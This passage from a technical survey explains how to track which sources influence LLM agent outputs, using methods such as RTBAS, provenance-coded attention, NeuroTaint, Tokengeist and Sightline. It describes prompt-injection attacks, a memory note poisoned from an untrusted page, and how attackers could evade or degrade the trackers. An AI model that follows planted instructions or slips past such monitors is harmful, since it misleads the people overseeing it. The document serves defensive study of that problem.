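Suppose the shop's trusted policy and an untrusted forum post both give the refund period as 37 days, and the model's whole answer is "37". That answer has a probability of 0.98 given both documents and 0.96 given the policy alone. Removing the post raises the perplexity from 1.02 to 1.04. This increase is within a tolerance of 0.2, so the system can drop the post and its label. If only the post contained the number, the probability without it might be 0.01 and the perplexity 100, so the label would stay.

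The search goes through labels rather than subsets of documents, so with only "trusted" and "untrusted", it has one alternative to test, however many documents there are. If 14 documents each have their own label, there are $2^{14}$, or about 16,000, alternatives. The search skips many of these by assuming that extra documents never make an answer less probable. This assumption can fail because irrelevant text can distract a model, so the search may miss a label that would have passed.

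Step 4 makes such mistakes safe because the returned answer comes from a run without the dropped documents, even if the search dropped one wrongly or an attacker misled it. The dropped documents can affect only whether the search succeeds, since they helped produce the first answer. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could add distracting text to prevent a less restrictive label. Someone who sees only public answers might also learn a little about secret documents from whether an answer appears.

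The mistakes can still make answers worse. Perplexity averages over tokens, so a large change in the probability of one important word barely changes the perplexity of a long answer. Suppose the assistant writes 100 tokens, and removing the policy lowers the probability of "37" from nearly 1 to 0.01 while leaving the others near 1. The perplexity rises only from 1 to $100^{1/100} \approx 1.05$. With a tolerance of 0.2, the system would drop the policy and generate the answer again. The new answer would quite possibly give the wrong refund period, even though its label would be correct.

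### How well the search works

As a baseline, Siddiqui and colleagues prompted the model itself to identify which documents had influenced the answer. They compared the two approaches using Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters.

The first test spread invented identity numbers and birth dates over 14 documents, and often more than one combination of documents was enough to answer a question. The search found exactly the right set of labels for 86% of the questions with either model. The baseline did so for 1.6% with the small model and 12.7% with the large one.

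News articles were harder. A less restrictive label was possible for 647 of 3,465 questions, and the search found it for 57% of these with the small model and 39% with the large one. Of the labels it relaxed, 23% with the small model and 19% with the large one were too permissive, so the system would have regenerated those answers without a document they needed.

The third test is closest to how an agent is used. It has 40 handwritten conversations in which a tool returns a trusted and an untrusted result, and the untrusted one is unnecessary in 20 of them. In one of those 20, a user asks for New York's population, the trusted result gives 8.4 million, the untrusted one gives "around 8 million", and the assistant answers 8.4 million. The search correctly relaxed 17 of the 20 labels with the small model and 19 with the large one. The baseline, which simply asks the model, relaxed 9 and 16,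 so with the large model it did nearly as well as the search. The widely quoted figure of 85% comes from the 17 of 20 and is an improvement over labelling everything untrusted.

Siddiqui and colleagues also tried the search on a nearest-neighbour language model. This design computes one next-token distribution from the question alone and another from a look-up table built from the documents, much like the table in TokenShapley, and then mixes them:

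$$p(y \mid x, C) = \gamma\, p_{\text{table}}(y \mid x, C) + (1-\gamma)\, p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x).$$

Trying another set of documents changes only the first term, so the search needs just one extra run of the model. But this method was much less accurate, and found the right labels for only 53% and 58% of the questions about identity numbers.

The formula gives memory its own term, which is useful for tracing, though Siddiqui and colleagues don't pursue this. In the doubled case, suppose the table gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.90, the model alone gives it 0.98, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. The total is 0.94, of which 0.45 comes from the travel page and 0.49 from the model. The split exists because the designers kept the two sources apart until the last step. An ordinary transformer mixes them in every layer, so nobody can read off such a split.

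### When the model could have answered anyway

Suppose the travel page is untrusted, and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.99 with the page and 0.97 without it. Removing the page raises the perplexity by only 0.02, so the search drops it, and the model answers again from the question alone. If the model writes "Canberra", the system returns that answer without the page's label.

The label is correct even though the page agreed with the answer, and even if the model copied the word from the page on the first run, because the label describes the second answer, which the page could not have influenced. ContextCite makes almost the same measurement but uses it to explain the first answer, and a small effect from removing the page can't show whether the model used the page. Siddiqui and colleagues don't need to know whether it did, because they replace the first answer with one whose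 possible sources they have restricted. When no documents are left, the only possible sources are the question and the weights.

The search usually keeps a document's label when the document contradicts the model's memory. For example, if the model remembers a refund period of 30 days but the policy's period is 37, the model will assign "37" a low probability without the policy, so a short answer would keep the policy's label.

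An answer can still be false when its label lacks the page's mark, though. Training data includes much of the open web, so the model may have learned the claim from the same page that the system just dropped as untrusted. In that case, the claim is labeled trusted because it came from the weights, even though the page is labeled untrusted in the prompt.

### RTBAS, which chooses the sources first

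*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle at every step of an agent's work. A screener picks the parts of the conversation that the next step needs, and the program joins their labels. The program then blanks out everything with a more restrictive label than the joined one before the model writes its reply or requests a tool. If the joined label breaks the policy for that tool, the user has to confirm the call.

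One version of the screener prompts a language model to identify the relevant parts. In the other, the agent writes a draft, a small open model processes the conversation and the draft, and a trained classifier uses that model's attention, weighted by gradients, to predict which parts are relevant. The classifier was right 81% of the time on test data. As with Siddiqui's method, its mistakes can make the reply less useful but not less secure, because the final reply comes from a run without the blanked text.

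However, the system blanks passages by label, even though the screener chooses them individually. If one untrusted page is relevant and the only labels are "trusted" and "untrusted", all the other untrusted pages stay in the prompt too. The reply's label covers all the untrusted pages, so it doesn't identify which one mattered.

On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that broke its policies. One planted instruction got through in text that the researchers had labelled trusted, which no system of this kind can prevent. Without attacks, task completion fell by 10% with the model judge and 7.4% with the attention screener. The losses were largest on the chat tasks, where agents often have to act on text from outside websites. These figures aren't comparable with those for FIDES, because the two teams chose different labels and policies.

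In a separate test of 37 tasks involving private data, asking the user about every call led to needless questions in 30% of tasks. The judge reduced this to 8% and the attention screener to 16%. But in 11% of tasks, each also blanked out private data that the agent legitimately needed, when the user should have been asked instead. Screening roughly doubled the running time and cost of the banking tasks.

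### An origin code inside the model

All these systems keep their labels outside the model, which sees ordinary text. In *Origin Is All You Need*, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) instead put a code for each token's origin into the network. Their Provenance-Aware Transformers use 0 for the operator's instructions, 1 for the model's own output, 2 for the user and other permitted text, and 3 for untrusted material. The application assigns the codes based on the text's source.

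The model adds a learned vector for the code to each token's embedding. It also adds a number to every attention score, depending on the codes $r_t$ and $r_i$ of the two positions:

$$s_{ti} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt d} + B_{r_t r_i}.$$

The table $B$ has 16 entries, and all layers and heads share it. Before the last stage of training, the entries for user text or model output attending to untrusted text are strongly negative, and the rest are zero. If a head would otherwise split its attention equally between the user's question and an untrusted page, an entry of −10 would reduce the page's weight from 0.5 to about 0.00005.

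This works well against planted instructions. On three collections of attacks that were not in the training data, the success rate against Llama 3 8B was at most 0.03%. A version with the same final training but no origin code had rates of 0.3% to 8.6%. Most of this protection comes from the table, since setting its entries to zero after training raised the rates to between 68% and 90%.

The code affects the model's behaviour but does not track where its answer comes from. Every token the model writes gets code 1, whether it came from memory, the question or an untrusted page. An overseer who reads the codes afterwards therefore learns only who supplied each part of the prompt. If the model did summarise an untrusted page, the summary would be coded as the model's own words at the next step.

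The design could still support a conclusion about the source if the negative entries were infinite. This would build attention knockout into the model, so untrusted text could not affect the answer. With finite entries, some influence can get through. Attacks that Zhang and colleagues optimised with full access to the model's weights succeeded about 1.5% of the time.

Blocking the text also blocks the facts in it. Zhang and colleagues note that the model suppresses legitimate documents with code 3 as well as malicious ones. They found that answers to ordinary requests suffered little, with a judge preferring the new Llama model's answers to the original's 48.8% of the time, but that test didn't require the model to use untrusted documents. If the shop's refund policy had code 3, the assistant would probably miss the 37 days and answer from memory. To avoid this, the shop would have to give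 the policy code 2, which would leave the model with no protection against an instruction hidden in it.

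## Tracking sources across the steps of an agent

The methods described so far mostly concern text that is still in the prompt. An agent that works over several days rarely keeps everything there. It may read a page, write a summary, store a note and act on the note once the page is no longer in the prompt. To trace the action back to the page, an overseer has to follow the page's influence through the texts the agent wrote in between.

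### From a web page to a refund

Suppose the shop's agent handles a faulty lamp in four steps.

1. On Monday, an employee asks the agent to check a supplier's website. The agent retrieves a page about a wiring fault in lamp model L4.
2. The agent writes a summary: "L4 lamps may be unsafe to ship."
3. It stores a note in its long-term memory: "L4: refund at once, don't ask for the lamp back."
4. On Thursday, in a new session, a customer asks to return an L4 lamp. The program adds the note to the prompt, and the agent calls the refund tool with an order number and a price.

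Thursday's prompt contains the customer's message, the refund policy and the note, but not the page. The tool call repeats nothing from the page or the note, because the order number came from the customer and the price came from the shop's records. The note affected only the agent's choice of tool. This is an implicit flow, like the one on line 4 of the toy program, and the chain leading to it began with ordinary rewording.

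A method that examines only Thursday's call can trace the action back to the note but not to the page. Deleting the note would probably change the action, but the page isn't in that call's context, so the method can't test the effect of deleting it. The agent wrote the note itself, so if the program trusts the agent's own text, it will also trust whatever the note took from the untrusted page.

The plain taint rule avoids this mistake if the program saves labels with the note. But the note then gets every label from Monday's conversation, including those of pages that had nothing to do with lamps. When the agent reads the note on Thursday, that day's conversation inherits all of these labels, and so does anything the agent then stores. Label creep therefore continues from one session to the next.

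### NeuroTaint, which searches the log for evidence

*Ghost in the Agent* presents NeuroTaint, an agent tracker that also saves labels with stored text and restores them when the agent retrieves that text. But it reports a source only if it finds evidence that the source affected an action. NeuroTaint analyzes the agent's log after the run. A policy file lists the tools whose results may contain an attacker's text, such as web search, and the tools that can do harm, such as sending email. NeuroTaint links the calls to these tools in a graph.

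For each potentially harmful call, it first looks for the source's content in the call's arguments, using four checks.

1. It adds a unique code to the text that a source tool returns and looks for that code in the arguments.
2. It looks for shared wording, which must make up at least 15% of the shorter text.
3. A small separate model turns each text into a vector, and NeuroTaint measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction. The similarity must be at least 0.60, or 0.85 for text retrieved from memory.
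4. It repeats the third check on short pieces of the source, because one relevant paragraph has little effect on the vector for a long page.

If all four checks fail, NeuroTaint tests for causal influence. It replaces the source's text with something neutral, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call. In the lamp example, the verdict would probably depend on this test, since the arguments contain nothing from the page.

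With the published prompt, the model predicts what the agent would do, so its answer is an estimate of an intervention's result. The model also supplies its own confidence. NeuroTaint replaces one source at a time. If the fault had appeared on two supplier pages, replacing only one would not change the refund, and NeuroTaint could miss both pages, as leave-one-out does with duplicated text.

The main test, TaintBench, has 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios have a flow from a source to a harmful tool. The comparison system, based on FIDES, in effect treats a path from a source tool to a harmful tool as strong evidence of a flow.

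| Kind of scenario | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by the FIDES baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Implicit influence on a tool call | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Flow through several rewordings | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Other flows | 88 | 87 | 55 |
| No flow, but source and output share a topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| No flow, and memory could supply the output | 6 | 1 | 3 |
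| Other scenarios without a flow | 180 | 1 | 94 |

NeuroTaint's F1 score is 0.928 and the baseline's is 0.522. This gap is weak evidence about FIDES itself, the system Costa and colleagues built, because flagging all 400 scenarios would have scored 0.667. Of the baseline's 92 misses, 40 are in four frameworks where it flagged nothing, which suggests that it wasn't tracking their tools at all. FIDES labels each reply based on everything in the conversation, so it shouldn't miss a flow within one session. It could miss a flow between sessions if the program didn't save the labels, so NeuroTaint's advantage is more credible in those scenarios.

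The 14 false alarms on shared topics are worrying despite their small number, because a RAG assistant's answer is nearly always on the same topic as the retrieved pages, whether or not the model used them. Suppose a product had 100 flows and 100 non-flows, and half of the non-flows involved a shared topic. At the rates in the table, NeuroTaint would flag about 94 flows and 51 non-flows, so only 65% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 92% on TaintBench.

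The settings also helped NeuroTaint. They required a similarity of 0.95 rather than 0.60 in safe control scenarios, where any alarm is false. This made false alarms less likely, but a company couldn't do the same because it doesn't know in advance which runs are safe.

The labels describe what each scenario was designed to do, which may differ from what the agent did. NeuroTaint's recall fell from 0.935 to 0.547 when Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agent instead of GPT-4.1 mini. The researchers attribute this to the stronger model stopping some attacks before they reached a harmful tool. In those runs, NeuroTaint may have been right to report no flow, even though the result was counted as a miss.

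NeuroTaint and the baseline had almost the same F1 scores on two older benchmarks, about 0.99 on InjecAgent and 0.76 on ToolEmu. Those benchmarks record whether an agent did something unsafe, which is easier to detect than the source that caused it. An audit adds 0.25 seconds per run on average, and each causal question uses about 457 tokens.

### Tokengeist, which repeats attribution backwards

Another approach is to start from the answer and work backwards instead of carrying labels forward. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) does this with existing attribution methods. It scores all the earlier turns of a conversation for their influence on a chosen phrase, then keeps up to three of the highest-scoring ones. Its next step depends on who produced each turn.

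- If the user or the system prompt supplied the text, the trace ends there.
- If the model wrote it, the program runs the attribution method again, this time to explain that turn from the turns before it.
- If a tool returned it, the program goes to the model's request for that tool and continues from there, because the request determined what the tool returned.

The trace stops after eight links. The program then keeps only the links that score at least 85% as high as the strongest link from the same turn.

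In one example, an airline's agent tells a customer that travel insurance will cover a full refund. A single pass of attribution gives the highest score to a tool result confirming the cancellation, which doesn't mention insurance. The recursive trace goes through an earlier turn, in which the agent decided that the customer was eligible, to the customer's health reason and a booking record with an insurance field. Tang and colleagues call the single-pass failure "provenance collapse". It happens because the model has already absorbed the original source into an intermediate turn, so the final answer hardly attends to the source.

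The test covered 3,592 phrases from 622 conversations in two collections, ConFETTI and TauBench, and excluded the conversations used to choose the program's settings. The table shows the percentage of original sources found and the F1 score for links between turns, both averaged over four open models.

| Method | Links, ConFETTI | Links, TauBench | Sources, ConFETTI | Sources, TauBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
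| Attention, one pass | 38.4 | 18.8 | 33.7 | 15.4 |
| Attention, recursive | 70.3 | 52.5 | 91.9 | 86.9 |
| ContextCite, one pass | 38.1 | 17.1 | 39.1 | 24.0 |
| ContextCite, recursive | 65.8 | 48.6 | 83.9 | 78.2 |

Recursion helps most when there are several links between a source and the answer. On ConFETTI, among sources within four turns of the answer, one pass of attention found 65% of those one link away but only 30% of those two or three links away. The recursive version found about 90% in both cases. The number of links therefore matters independently of the number of turns.

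Part of the improvement comes from the fixed rule that connects a tool's result to its request. Adding only this rule to one pass of attention produces over half of the gain in links on ConFETTI and about a third on TauBench. But it raises the share of original sources found on TauBench by less than one point, so almost all of that gain comes from recursion.

"Original sources" in this test are mostly the user's messages. In the lamp example, the supplier's page is a tool result, so the trace would continue past it to the employee's request. The page would still appear in the graph, but finding it wouldn't count toward the 86.9%. F1 over all the turns in the graph is a more relevant measure for someone looking for an untrusted page. On TauBench, it rose from about 22 to 69 for attention.

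Four language models annotated the phrases, and the reference graphs followed the majority. People reviewed 100 targets and settled the 1.1% of cases where no two models agreed closely enough. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the graphs are an annotation standard rather than a record of the model's internal causes. Good scores therefore show that the method finds turns containing the relevant information, which is closer to identifying what supports an output than what caused it.

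These graphs don't represent the model's internal memory either. The program always keeps the highest-scoring turn, so it would trace a fact to some part of the conversation even if the model had recalled it from its weights. The conversations also don't cover long-term memory across many sessions. To trace Thursday's refund to Monday's page, someone would have to join the two sessions and connect the stored note to the turn in which the agent wrote it.

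Recursive attention takes about 0.6 seconds per phrase on ConFETTI and 1.2 on TauBench, compared with 0.2 seconds for one pass on ConFETTI. The ContextCite version runs the model 64 times at each step, with different sentences hidden from attention. It takes 23 seconds on ConFETTI and 70 on TauBench, and the slowest phrase took almost 14 minutes. The ContextCite version also found fewer original sources, so attention is the better choice for routine checks.

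### GIF and Sightline on recorded agents

GIF and Sightline examine the model's internals at each step, and researchers have tested both on agents. Štorek and colleagues ran GIF on three benchmarks with six open models as agents. Two of them, AgentDojo and MSB, contain planted instructions, and the third, AgentDAM, tests whether a web-browsing agent reveals private data.

For each tool call, they ranked the tokens in the prompt by GIF score and computed the share of the top 50 that were in the planted instruction or the private data. A run's score was the highest share among its calls. They tested whether this score separated runs in which the agent broke the policy from runs in which it didn't.

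| Benchmark | GIF, AUROC | Simpler gradient, AUROC | RTBAS attention, AUROC | GIF, average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 91 | 90 | 84 | 70 |
| MSB | 92 | 92 | 76 | 93 |
| AgentDAM | 75 | 74 | 57 | 44 |

The simpler gradient uses only the score of the token the model produced. It does almost as well as GIF here, so most of GIF's success comes from using gradients rather than from its measure of information. With only the top five tokens, GIF is one to three points ahead on AgentDojo and AgentDAM and tied on MSB.

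Štorek and colleagues describe GIF's recall as near-perfect even before a second check. Any score can reach high recall with a low enough threshold, so the number of false alarms matters as much. The last column gives the share of alarms that were correct, averaged over all levels of recall. On AgentDAM it is 44%, so GIF alone would raise many false alarms about private data. The test also used the benchmark's record of which tokens an attacker had planted. An overseer would know only that a page was untrusted, and most of its text might be harmless.

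The second check is a language model that sees one to three highlighted passages and decides whether to allow the action. It performed 0.97 to 1.22 times as well as the same model reading the whole run. With one passage, it used 27% to 37% as many tokens on AgentDojo and MSB.

When a model with 0.6 billion parameters computed the GIF scores for runs by Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B on AgentDojo, F1 changed by at most 0.7 points. But the second check made every final decision and may have compensated for a worse ranking, so the result is weaker evidence that the small model's scores are accurate.

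Xu and colleagues tested Sightline as an aid to a label-tracking system. They replayed recorded turns from a Qwen3-8B agent under attack on AgentDojo and compared methods on 120 of them, which contained 517 pairs of an input and a tool call. They allowed a miss rate of 5%, compared with 1% in their main tests. Sightline removed 50.0% of the label creep (labels from inputs that the call had not used), with a measured miss rate of 3.9%. The next best method, AttnTrace, removed 38.3%, and none of the other six, including GIF, removed more than 15.7%.

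They then applied a policy like that of FIDES, which blocks a consequential call if it carries an untrusted label. It blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack. This is encouraging, but a system that let through 8% of such calls would still have about a 6% chance of stopping all 34. Because the turns were recordings, the test also doesn't show how many more tasks an agent would complete with half of the false labels gone.

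The two sets of results can't be ranked against each other, because GIF scored differently in each. With Qwen3-8B as the agent on AgentDojo, GIF had an AUROC of 93% in the test by Štorek and colleagues but at most 73.6% in the test by Xu and colleagues, where Sightline had 84.6%.

Štorek and colleagues judged whole runs by the order of tokens within each call, while Xu and colleagues judged single calls by the size of the flow from the planted text, a measure that the model's confidence distorts. Sightline's 50.0% is the share of unnecessary labels removed at one chosen threshold. An AUROC covers every threshold and doesn't show how many labels a system could safely drop.

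### How misses add up

A low miss rate for one step can be a high one for a long chain. If a tracker drops the page's label when the agent writes the summary, the later steps have no label to pass on. With a miss rate of $m$ per step and independent misses, the chance of losing a chain of $n$ steps is

$$1-(1-m)^n, \qquad 1-0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%.$$

At 5% per step, ten steps would lose 40% of chains.

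The assumption that misses are independent is probably wrong. Xu and colleagues observe that flows at the same point in a program tend to be missed together because they share a prompt template. If all ten misses always coincided, the tracker would lose only 1% of chains. As long as each step has a miss rate of 1%, the tracker can't lose more than 10%, the sum of the ten rates, however the misses are related. An attacker who finds wording that the tracker overlooks can push the miss rate above 1%.

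Each step needs a miss rate of 0.1% to keep the loss over ten steps below 1% without assuming that the steps are independent. The calibration rule used in Sightline requires at least 999 independent examples of true flows to reach that rate, and the lower threshold would clear fewer unused inputs.

False labels persist too. If the tracker wrongly lists an unrelated page as a source of the note on Monday, later steps can't correct the mistake, because Thursday's action does depend on the note. RTBAS avoids losing labels by generating each reply without the text it has dropped.

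### Acting on a verdict

How much error an overseer can accept depends on what happens next. To block an action, the overseer needs a verdict before the action happens. NeuroTaint audits finished runs, so it can't stop the first bad refund, whereas Sightline can collect its measurements while the model writes. If a payment can't be reversed, it may be safer to keep every label and accept the false alarms, since even a 1% miss rate can let a harmful call through.

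Asking for verification suits actions that can wait. The shop's agent could show an employee the note and the supplier's page before refunding the lamp, and a trace like Tokengeist's would help find the page. A language model could do a first review, but how well it works depends on the model. In *Ghost in the Agent*, language models judged whether each of the 203 flows that NeuroTaint had flagged was unsafe. GPT-4.1 mini dismissed all 16 false alarms, but also 61 of the 187 real flows. Claude Opus 4.6 dismissed the same 16 false alarms and only 8 real flows.

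Finding that a document didn't influence an answer is useful when the agent was supposed to follow that document. If the assistant tells a customer she has 30 days and the tracker finds no influence from the retrieved policy, the answer may have come from memory, and the program can hold it back for checking. If the tracker misses a real influence, it raises a false alarm about an answer that did use the policy. Suppose 950 of 1,000 answers use the policy and 50 don't. A tracker that misses the influence in 1% of the 950 and correctly finds none in 60% of the 50 would flag about 10 answers wrongly and 30 correctly. Three quarters of the alarms would be right, but 20 answers that didn't use the policy would go unnoticed.

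Keeping a record is worthwhile even when the verdict is too uncertain to use for anything else. If the supplier later withdraws its warning about the L4 lamp, the shop can look up which notes came from that page and which refunds followed from them. An employee can rule out a false link in a few minutes, but a missing link leaves a bad note in use. The shop should save the full prompts and tool results along with the labels, so that it can trace the chain again if the tracker missed a step.
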